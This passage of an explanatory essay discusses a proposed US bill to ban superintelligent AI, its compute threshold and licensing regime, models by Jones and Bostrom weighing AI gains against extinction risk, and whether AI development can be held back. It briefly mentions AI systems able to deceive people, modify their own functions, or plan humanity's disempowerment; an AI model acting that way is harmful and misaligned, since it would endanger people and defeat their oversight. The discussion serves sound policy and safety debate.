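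A system that does the work of a capable accountant, lawyer, programmer and engineer, but no better than they do, would be illegal forever under the earlier wording. Under the later wording, a company could build it once the pause was over and the regulator had approved.

The difference is smaller for the systems that companies are likely to build. Because an AI's skills develop unevenly, as Grace argued, a system that was human-competent overall might well exceed people in most domains, depending on how the domains are counted. The choice of which people to compare it with matters even more. If the standard is an average adult, the best models of late 2026 may already be close to meeting the definition, at least in written work, but if it is the leading expert in each field, human-competent AI would be clearly legal. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the technology blogger Ganglani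 (2026) concludes that no model on the market meets the definition. That is plausible if a system must exceed people, but much less certain if it only has to match them on a broad range of tasks.

The definition also covers any system capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment or destruction of humanity, even if it isn't good at most things. Ganglani gives the example of a narrow model that can design a pathogen. Covering such systems makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but it means the law would treat some specialised tools as superintelligence.

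The bill also bans systems that show what Roll Call calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, this would prohibit products that people use every day, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie for a character in a novel. Under a narrower reading, someone would have to decide how much deception is too much. Self-improvement also comes in degrees, as Ganglani notes, and a program that automatically searches for better training settings already does a little of it. A regulator could replace these terms with tests, for example by measuring how much a model improves a beginner's chance of producing a dangerous virus. But a company could not test a model before it existed, so it could not know for certain that a training run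 was legal until the run had finished.

### What a limit of 10^25 operations would catch

Companies can, however, calculate in advance how much computing a training run will use, and the bill bases its pause on that amount. According to Landes, the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4 took about twice that much, and the larger models that companies have trained since 2023 almost certainly exceed the limit too. The pause would therefore stop work on the successors to most leading chatbots.

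Published figures show where the line would fall among older models. OpenAI reported the computation used to train GPT-3, and Meta did the same for the largest version of Llama 3.1. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the size of its V3 model and the amount of training data, which are enough to estimate the computation. Training takes about six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

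| Model | Released | Training operations | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 3 × 10^24 | No |

The pause would cover the original GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3, which did better on most standard tests. Improving efficiency causes this problem, which Aguirre's cap also faces, but it is worse for the pause because its limit is a hundredth of his. At the rate of improvement he cites, matching GPT-4's performance after one year would take only 8 × 10^24 operations, which the pause would allow.

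Amazon's open model Ergo, which Jeff Bezos unveiled on 1 December 2026, is a borderline case. Phillips reports that it uses 55 billion parameters for each token. By the same arithmetic, it would exceed the limit if Amazon trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek used. Anyone can download and adapt Ergo, so even if it exceeded the limit, the government would find it very hard to stop people from further developing copies already on private computers.

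An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, set its threshold at 10^26 operations and let a cabinet secretary propose a new definition. GPT-4 would have been well below that threshold. A higher threshold exempts more harmless models but also more dangerous ones, and no single number separates the two for long. Regulators can still sensibly use a count of operations to decide which models to examine, but it is a poor way to decide which ones are dangerous.

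A low threshold would still allow many useful systems. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. Programs such as AlphaFold took far less than 10^25 operations to train, so they could continue unless they had one of the banned capabilities.

### The power of the licensing body

The bill would give its new Department of Artificial Intelligence broad powers. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and further approval to deploy them. The department could inspect models before release and order companies to disconnect dangerous ones from the internet, change them or shut them down. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so its officials might briefly have access to a system that nobody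 else could legally possess.

MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that the bill's "corporate death penalty" would require a company to dissolve and give up its charter. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide adds that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who broke the law recklessly. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so someone who was unaware of the risk should not be convicted. Even so, if the limits of the ban were unclear, a cautious lawyer would probably tell her clients to avoid any work that might fall under it.

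A department with these powers could abuse them. An American president can fire cabinet secretaries, so he could tell one to delay a hostile company's approvals and hurry a friendly one's. Donald Trump said in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A secretary who worked for him would be unlikely to enforce a ban on it. Large companies could also use the paperwork to their advantage, since they can afford compliance staff and a new competitor may not be able to.

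Sanders would answer that power is already concentrated. In his December speech he said that people who dismiss the danger are asking the public to trust the honesty of the billionaires who own the big AI companies. Voters can at least remove the president who appoints a secretary, and courts can overrule the secretary's decisions. An independent commission whose members served fixed terms would be somewhat better protected than a cabinet department, though Trump has dismissed members of such commissions too. Requiring published reasons for each approval would make favouritism easier to detect. These concerns are good reasons to redesign the department, but not to let companies license themselves.

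### Development abroad

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement because they fear development would continue elsewhere. The bill would commit the United States to seeking such agreements and using export controls, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not other countries joined.

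How much this objection matters depends on what makes superintelligence dangerous. If nobody could control it, a country that built it first would lose along with everyone else, and other governments would have reason to stop too once they understood this. If its makers could control it, a country that held back might be at the mercy of one that built it. The objection is therefore strongest against people who fear misuse more than an accident, and Casar fears both.

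*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training everywhere. Members would track AI chips and check how they are used, so they would not have to trust one another. They would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, while people kept access to current, safe AI. Such an agreement would give laboratories much less reason to move abroad, but it would require inspectors to examine some of the world's most valuable and secret facilities. Campaigners are also seeking bans in individual countries. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is helping legislators outside Britain prepare bans similar to one that British lawmakers have sought.

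### The bill's prospects

By December 2026 neither chamber had voted on the bill. Landes lists both versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, as in committee. Some current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, had endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns about the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

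Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but the new Congress does not sit until January, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Sanders plans to introduce his bill again, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The new Congress would be friendlier to it, though many Democrats there have yet to support a ban. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so it would need many Republican votes to become law before he leaves office.

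## Can practical gains be weighed against risk and human values?

People who want to build human-competent AI quickly and people who want to ban it disagree, among other things, about how large a chance of catastrophe the gains would justify. Economists and philosophers who have tried to calculate this have reached answers ranging from almost zero to 97%. They mostly agree that successful AI would make people far richer or healthier, so much of the spread comes from what they chose to count.

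### A rule for when to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines a society whose only choice is how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a risk d that everyone dies. If people survive until they switch the AI off, they keep the level of consumption they have reached.

After T years, consumption c has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). Let u(c) stand for how good a year of life is at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The society wants to make e^(−dT) × u(c) as large as possible. Running the AI for one more year has two effects:

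- It puts everything people have at risk, for an expected loss of d × u(c).
- It raises consumption by a fraction g, for a gain of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the benefit of one extra unit of consumption.

The society should continue while the gain is larger than the loss and stop when they are equal. Rearranging gives the rule:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. Economists typically value preventing the death of a 40-year-old at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that person might still live, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

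Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then g/d is 10, and the society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. How fast this happens depends on the shape of u(c).

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. The value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 only when the logarithm of consumption has risen by 4, which makes people about 55 times richer and takes 40 years. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

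With a curvature of 2, each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the one before. If today's consumption is 1, utility is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Life today therefore scores 6, and no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7. The value of a year of life is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%. The society stops after about 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction over that time.

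The rule is just as sensitive to the risk. If d is 2% instead of 1%, g/d is 5, which is less than 6, so the society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up" and that the real uncertainty surely includes both.

The higher curvature is easier to believe, because under logarithmic utility a society offered infinite consumption should accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones himself finds unappealing. But the starting value of 6 is based on how people treat small risks. Valuing a life at $10 million, for example, means that a worker wants about $1,000 to take on a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed. Nobody has comparable evidence about what people would want for a one-in-three chance. The worker can also turn the job down, which most people could not do with an extinction risk from AI.

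### How longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. Adoption raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. With a curvature of 2, society should go ahead only if the extinction risk is below 4.9%. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because life cannot score above 7 however much people consume.

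The limit rises to 29% if AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. Cures strengthen the case for building AI much more than growth does, because extra wealth matters less the richer people become, while an extra year of life is worth as much as a year lost to extinction.

The result assumes that, without AI, medicine would never lower the death rate. If narrower tools like those discussed earlier could deliver half the reduction, the same formula gives a limit of about 18% for the more powerful system.

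Jones gets a stranger result when he gives the future more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, weighting the future more makes society more cautious, because extinction destroys more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. He explains this with a simpler case in which the same number of people are born every year. If they live twice as long, twice as many are alive at any time, and someone who adds up everybody's wellbeing would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for this. But doubling the number of births would produce the same total, and hardly anyone would accept a 50% chance of human extinction in order to have more babies. The high figure seems to come much more from counting more people than from the value of a long life to the person who lives it.

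### Whether future generations count

Two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to reach opposite conclusions about delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with what is lost by settling space later. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars and that each could support some 10 billion people. On these figures, each second of delay loses the chance of more than 10 trillion human lives.

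Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument appears to favour hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Because one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

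That conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive now will die eventually. People now have about 40 years left on average. He supposes superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below 97%.

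This limit depends largely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%. If it gave them five, the limit would be 11%. Bostrom's method also treats a small chance of an enormously long life as better than a normal life, and he acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

Whether to delay superintelligence depends heavily on whose lives are counted. Suppose that launching it today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, that ten years of safety research would reduce this risk to 15%, and that success would end nearly all deaths from disease and old age. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths from launching now is 1.6 billion. During a ten-year wait, about 620 million of these people would die of ordinary causes, and a 15% risk to the remaining 7.4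 billion would add 1.1 billion expected deaths, for a total of about 1.7 billion. If only people alive today count, launching now is better. Waiting would be better only if the research brought the risk below about 13%.

Now suppose, with the same facts about AI, that humanity could otherwise last another million years, with 10 billion people born each century. That would be 100 trillion lives, and reducing the risk by five percentage points would save an expected 5 trillion of them. The extra 100 million deaths from waiting are tiny in comparison.

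Even someone who gives moral weight to future people has reason not to delay AI forever, because something else could end humanity in the meantime. If nuclear war and engineered diseases together had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so each year, a ten-year delay would carry about a 1% chance of extinction. The delay would therefore have to reduce the risk from AI by about a percentage point to be worthwhile. Binder (2021) included such background dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

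Both ways of counting have implications that are hard to accept. If only living people matter, the only loss from human extinction is what the last people lose. Counting all possible people equally would justify almost any sacrifice by the living that slightly improved the odds for trillions of others. Most people probably believe something in between. They want humanity to continue, for their grandchildren and for what people have built over centuries, but they would not let their parents die for a one-in-a-million improvement in its prospects.

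### How long to wait

In practice, the choice is usually about when to launch superintelligence, so Bostrom also calculates how long living people should wait while safety research reduces the risk. His model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points, which is roughly the share of people who die of ordinary causes in that year, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is more than nine years, and at 5%, he would launch immediately.

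The annual death rate in this model is too high for short delays. Bostrom chose one in 40 because people have about 40 years left on average, but most of them will die towards the end of that time. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the population, not 2.5%. At 0.75%, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The correct wait is a little shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years. If the starting risk is 5%, launching immediately remains the best choice.

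Whether to launch also depends on other assumptions. If safety research makes no progress, Bostrom's basic model favours launching at once even when the risk is 95%. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the model still favours launching at a 20% risk but never at 50%. If people became confident that medical research elsewhere would produce treatments within five years that slow age-related decline by 90%, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to survive the wait.

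He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, and then be ready to pause before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that point, since researchers could study the system itself.

A pause at that stage could also be the most dangerous kind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose computing power keeps growing during a pause, so that it catches up quickly afterwards and spends less time at the later, riskier stages. In its scenario, a 12-month pause reduces the total risk if it starts immediately, but increases it if it starts after about month 13, because by then the developer has a more dangerous model on its computers while it waits. These results assume that developing AI twice as fast makes each step no more than twice as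 risky. Whether an early or a late pause is better therefore depends on how much researchers learn from a powerful system and how much harm it could do while they study it, and nobody has good measurements of either.

Errors are also easy to make in models like these. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in the code that had caused it to return suboptimal answers. With the corrected code, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

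Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he should be more willing to gamble than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. He seems to disagree with Bostrom largely about how likely that is.

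### How far estimates of the risk diverge

The formulas can't produce an answer without an estimate of the risk, and experts' estimates differ widely. Mekelberg's *AI should be about humans harnessing machines* discusses an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that AI has a 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence.

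Larger groups give lower estimates of the risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another but hardly changed their minds.

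These people were not all answering the same question. Some considered the next decade and others the whole century, and some included outcomes that humanity would survive. Most forecasters also allow for precautions that governments and companies might take, whereas a decision to launch depends on the risk as things stand. The surveys also predate the systems of 2026. But differences in wording cannot explain a gap between less than 1% and near certainty. Unlike weather forecasts, these estimates can't be checked against past cases, because nobody has seen a superintelligence.

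| What the calculation counts | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Faster growth (Jones, curvature 2) | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once (Jones, curvature 2) | 7.1% |
| Faster growth and half the death rate (Jones, curvature 2) | 29% |
| 20 extra years for living people (Bostrom) | 33% |
| A life expectancy of 1,400 years for living people (Bostrom) | 97% |

The table compares only launching AI at once with never launching it, so it leaves out Bostrom's 2003 argument for delaying the launch whenever that would make the future appreciably safer. The superforecasters' estimate is below every limit in the table, while an estimate near certainty is above nearly all of them. The surveyed researchers' 5% is just above the first limit, and Hubinger's 10% is above the first two but below the rest. For someone who accepts either the 5% or the 10% estimate, the decision depends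 mainly on whether AI would lengthen lives.

### Risk that nobody agreed to

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy decides for himself whether to have the operation, but building superintelligence would be more like operating on 8 billion people after asking only a few of them. Jones and Bostrom mostly write as if humanity were a single person choosing a gamble, so their calculations don't address who may choose it for everyone else.

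People impose risks on one another without asking. A driver slightly endangers every pedestrian she passes, and few people think she wrongs them. But the risk to each pedestrian is tiny, most pedestrians benefit from cars too, and the driver has to follow traffic laws and carry insurance. A company that took a 5% chance of killing everyone would meet none of these conditions. Nobody could avoid the risk, and if everyone died, no insurer or court could compensate the victims.

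The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) argues that everyone, expert or not, has a right to take part in debates about managing dangerous new technologies, and that technology executives have no right to decide on their own. This is a more workable standard of consent than unanimity, which would let one person's refusal stop any technology with side effects. People may still have to live with a decision they opposed, provided they could take part in the debate about it.

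A defender of speed can reply that delay also burdens people who never agreed to it, such as a woman with incurable cancer who might miss out on a treatment because of a pause. Her claim is serious, but it differs from the claim of someone whose life the launch would put at risk. Hospitals let patients die rather than take a kidney from an unwilling donor, because a sick person's need does not entitle anyone to use another person's body. Similarly, the woman's need gives society a strong reason to speed up cancer research, but it does not obviously entitle a company to risk the lives of people who have refused.

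This distinction means that a positive result in Jones's or Bostrom's calculation is not enough by itself to justify taking a risk, and that the larger the risk, the more a decision needs the agreement of those who would bear it. Some risks are still permissible. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion and the treatment would save millions, insisting on the distinction would seem perverse.

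### Unequal shares

These models also average over large differences between people. Jones points out that the rich should be more cautious than the poor, because they already live well and have more to lose. With a curvature of 2, a 1% yearly risk and 10% growth, his formula implies that a person who consumes the American average would run the AI for 4.5 years. Someone who consumes half as much would run it for about 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction, while someone who consumes twice as much would never start.

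This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If growth reached only the owners of AI companies, a poor family would bear the same risk of extinction and gain nothing, so under the rule they should refuse at any level of risk. Amodei is not confident that the gains will reach poor countries. Any argument that poor people should welcome the gamble therefore depends on how good the plan is for getting the gains to them.

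Age also divides people because, as Bostrom observes, the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Suppose that AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. A grandmother with five years left would improve her life expectancy by accepting any risk below 80%. Her grandson, who has 70 years left, should refuse any risk above 22%. If they settled on the average of these two limits, the grandmother would impose on the boy a risk that lowers his life expectancy. Bostrom recognises that she might well prefer to wait for his sake.

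He also argues that policy should perhaps give extra weight to people who are worse off, which would favour an earlier launch because many of them are poor, ill or close to death. This principle is reasonable for sharing out medicines but harder to apply to a gamble, because the children of poor families are also badly off and would lose almost their entire lives if it failed.

The people closest to the decision may have unusual incentives. Binder worries that selfish actors who value their own survival would take bigger risks than would be right for humanity, and that safer techniques might encourage them to launch sooner. Developers can also expect profits and fame that the average person in these models does not receive. Calculating what is best for humanity offers little protection if the people using the calculation are weighing their own interests instead.

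### Values without an exchange rate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) objects to choosing whatever produces the largest total. He finds this approach among computer scientists, economists and officials, who treat ethics as a matter of satisfying as many preferences as possible and often use wealth to measure success. Adding up preferences could justify feeding a few people to lions if enough spectators enjoyed it. Preferences can also come from prejudice, false information or having learned to expect very little.

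He proposes a "humanistic" ethics based on many separate values, including friendship, achievement, justice and mercy. On this view, how people reach a decision matters as well as the result, and taking part in work and politics is a large part of living well.

The first feature is the biggest problem for a formula. Tasioulas argues that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale ranks every combination of them. In his example, teaching is a better career than surgery for a particular person, but that person also has several other good careers to choose from, none of them best overall.

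Philosophers often test for this with a small improvement. Imagine one society that has cured most cancers but where hardly anyone has work that others need, and another where medicine advances slowly but most people have such work. Someone may be unable to say which is better. If the two were equally good, curing one more rare disease in the first society would make it better. But that person would probably still be undecided, so the two societies were not equal to begin with, and they differ in ways that a single score cannot capture. This cannot happen in Jones's model, because the score depends only on how much people consume and whether they are alive, and even the slightest improvement breaks a tie.

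Jones's model would also count people as better off if AI took their jobs and a government payment doubled their consumption. Tasioulas doubts that a basic income would be enough, because people would receive it passively, and he asks whether art, friendship, play or religion could replace what they had found in work. He thinks a machine can make a cancer diagnosis, where accuracy may be all that matters, but that a criminal sentence is different because a machine cannot share in the relationship between fellow citizens or answer for its decisions, even if its sentences are less biased. Weizenbaum had earlier made a similar objection to treating judgment as calculation.

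Tasioulas was writing mainly about narrow AI, and he doubted that AGI would arrive in the foreseeable future. His argument about values does not depend on that forecast, but it does not rule out every comparison. Extinction would end friendship, justice, achievement and everything else on his list, so nobody needs a common scale to see that it would be worse than slower medical progress. Incommensurability makes it harder to say how much lost work or self-government a cure is worth, but people can still compare a 1% risk of extinction with a 10% risk, or reject a plan that does worse on every value. Tasioulas himself says that some decisions are better than others even when no single one is best.

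### Whether anyone can refuse to weigh

Even when a government declines to put a price on lives, its decisions affect how many people die and from what causes. Permitting the launch of a human-competent AI means accepting some risk of catastrophe, while forbidding it means that some patients will go without treatments they might have had. Governments already make such choices when they set speed limits or decide which drugs a public health service will buy. If they refuse to calculate, the trade-off remains but is harder for anyone to see or criticise.

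This reply refutes the claim that comparing gains with risks is always wrong. It does not show that the two must be combined into a single sum, or that a few experts are entitled to make the comparison. A hospital ethics committee weighs a patient's suffering against her chances of recovery without giving either a number, and it can still explain its decision. A society can do the same, and it can also set limits before it starts weighing. Most countries, for example, forbid research on people who have not consented, however useful the results would be.

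Calculations are most useful when different assumptions lead to the same decision. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's model for living people favours waiting more than nine years, his earlier argument about future generations also favours waiting, and Jones's limits of 4.9% and 29% rule out a launch. In that case, people can reject a launch without settling the ethics of future people. If the risk were one in 100,000 and more research could not reduce it, all three approaches would favour going ahead, though a person who feared the loss of work or self-government might still object.

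If the risk from AI is between about 5% and 30%, as Hubinger and many surveyed researchers estimate, whether the gains justify it depends on whose lives count, how much longer AI would let people live, and what else they would have to give up. Defenders of calculation can still use it to show which assumption determines the result, and can ask for numbers from anyone who calls delay deadly or every risk unacceptable. Tasioulas and others who distrust a single scale can insist that a favourable total does not entitle a developer to risk other people's lives. If the facts are as uncertain as the estimates suggest, the decision also depends on who has to supply the evidence, which is the subject of the burden-of-proof argument.

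## Can development be held back at all?

Weighing the gains of human-competent AI against its risks is pointless if the technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. Many people in the industry talk as if it will. Some base this on how technology develops in general, some on the profits expected from AI, and others on rivalry between countries.

### The case that nobody can stop it

Bostrom (2009) makes the most careful general argument in *The Future of Humanity*. His "technological completion conjecture" is that, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Governments can change the order in which technologies arrive by funding one field instead of another, but progress elsewhere makes a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

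AI seems to fit this pattern. If language models became more efficient at the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, even if chips got no cheaper. A government can watch the few companies that can spend $100 million on a model, but not everyone who has $10,000. A halt would probably slow the research that produces these savings, but not stop it.

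Bostrom did not claim to have proved the conjecture. It would be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if people continued doing science but never developed something they could have. It also includes no timeline, and Bostrom notes that people who obtain a capability need not use it. Someone could accept the conjecture and still think governments can delay human-competent AI by 50 years.

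Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize to automate all work, go further in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that people can delay technological development but not prevent it, and compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley whatever barriers are put in its way. As evidence, they point out that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for two inventors of the telephone filed their papers on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

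Some think that AI able to replace people will outcompete tools that help them. A vacuum cleaner needs someone to push it, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. On this view, any country that refused such machines would soon fall far behind.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Besiroglu has said the company wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*. The founders gain if engineers and investors believe automation is certain, which is a good reason to check their argument but does not refute it.

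Luke Drago, who co-founded a different start-up, asks why anyone needs to be recruited to bring about an inevitable result. In *Technocalvinism* he compares Mechanize to Calvin, who taught that God had already decided who would be saved but still preached to convert people. Barnett and colleagues could answer that only the outcome is inevitable and that their engineers will help bring it about sooner. But then the date depends on people's choices, and supporters of a delay are asking for a later date.

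Drago's more serious objection is that nothing could prove the claim wrong. Barnett and colleagues can say that any technology developed early offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology left alone offered too small an advantage or has not had enough time. Drago also gives cases where people could have used a technology but did not, such as the peoples of ancient Mexico, who put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. This case partly supports Barnett and colleagues, however, because the Aztec empire fell to invaders with better weapons, although smallpox and local allies greatly helped the invaders.

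Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the argument ignores that people's ability to act together can change. He grants that humanity coordinates badly at present but says it has been improving. That is true over centuries. In 1800 no international body could inspect a country's factories, while today one inspects nuclear plants all over the world. It is much less clear whether coordination can improve fast enough for AI, since companies hope to build human-competent systems within years.

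### The argument from rivalry

The argument that persuades governments is about competition and doesn't depend on a theory of history. When Donald Trump was asked in September 2026 about calls to slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). If the United States stopped training new models for two years and China did not, the world would still get human-competent AI, but the United States would have given up the benefits of building it first and most of its influence over how it was built.

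Chinese officials can say the same about the United States, so each country's refusal to slow down gives the other a reason to refuse. Even if this argument is right, a leading country whose rivals are nine months behind and keep working at the same speed can stop for nine months before they catch up. A longer halt would need either the rivals' agreement or a way to slow them down, such as restricting sales of advanced chips.

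It also matters whether the rival is really racing. The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because physicists feared that Germany would get one first. Germany had given up on a large bomb programme by 1942, but the Americans did not learn this until late in the war. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard in 1944 that there would be no German bomb, he left the project. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the work continued even though the original reason for it had gone.

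### What people have held back before

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held some technologies back, but they think this works only when the technology offers little advantage or has a good substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did nearly the same job. Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a better test because those weapons had no substitute.

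The clearest success in holding back a technology is human reproductive cloning, which means making a child who is a genetic copy of another person. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. Nearly 30 years later, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. This is probably because few people want a cloned child. Strict enforcement can't explain it, since the work would need only a small laboratory and the United States has no federal ban. Dolly was also the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos, and no respectable doctor would offer a woman those odds. Barnett and colleagues add that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country any real competitive advantage. They are probably right, so the history of cloning is weak evidence about whether AI can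 be held back.

Biologists acted even earlier on mirror-image bacteria. The proteins in living things consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks, and a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody make one, and some gave up their own work towards it. This was a relatively small sacrifice because the technology was, by their estimate, at least a decade away, no company depended on it, and chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without a living cell. It is too soon to know whether the restraint will last.

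Restraint on nuclear weapons failed at first and then partly succeeded. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949 with help from spies. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb during the 1970s. Nine countries have it now, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Inspectors have been able to help because making the fuel takes rare materials and large plants, and the weapons have no private customers.

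| Technology | Cost | Demand | Ease of detection | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned people | Low | Very little | Hard | No credible case |
| Mirror bacteria | High | Little | Hard | Nobody has made one |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Strong, from governments | Fairly easy | Nine countries have them |
| Frontier AI | Very high, but falling for a given ability | Strong, from governments, companies and the public | Easy to find the data centres, hard to know what they compute | Several companies are racing |

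Demand is the largest difference between AI and the technologies that people have held back for long, none of which had customers like AI's. Hundreds of millions of people use AI every week, and investors expect to earn money from the next model.

Cost and detection are more favourable to limits on AI development, at least for now. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find them. But from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one running existing models for customers. A similar problem weakened the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It could keep the programme secret partly because the treaty had no inspections and a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant.

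A finished model is much harder to control than a data centre. Barnett and colleagues recall that in the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and tried to get manufacturers to use a chip with a government backdoor. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. A model's files can spread the same way, so governments have their best chance of restraining a dangerous system before anyone trains it.

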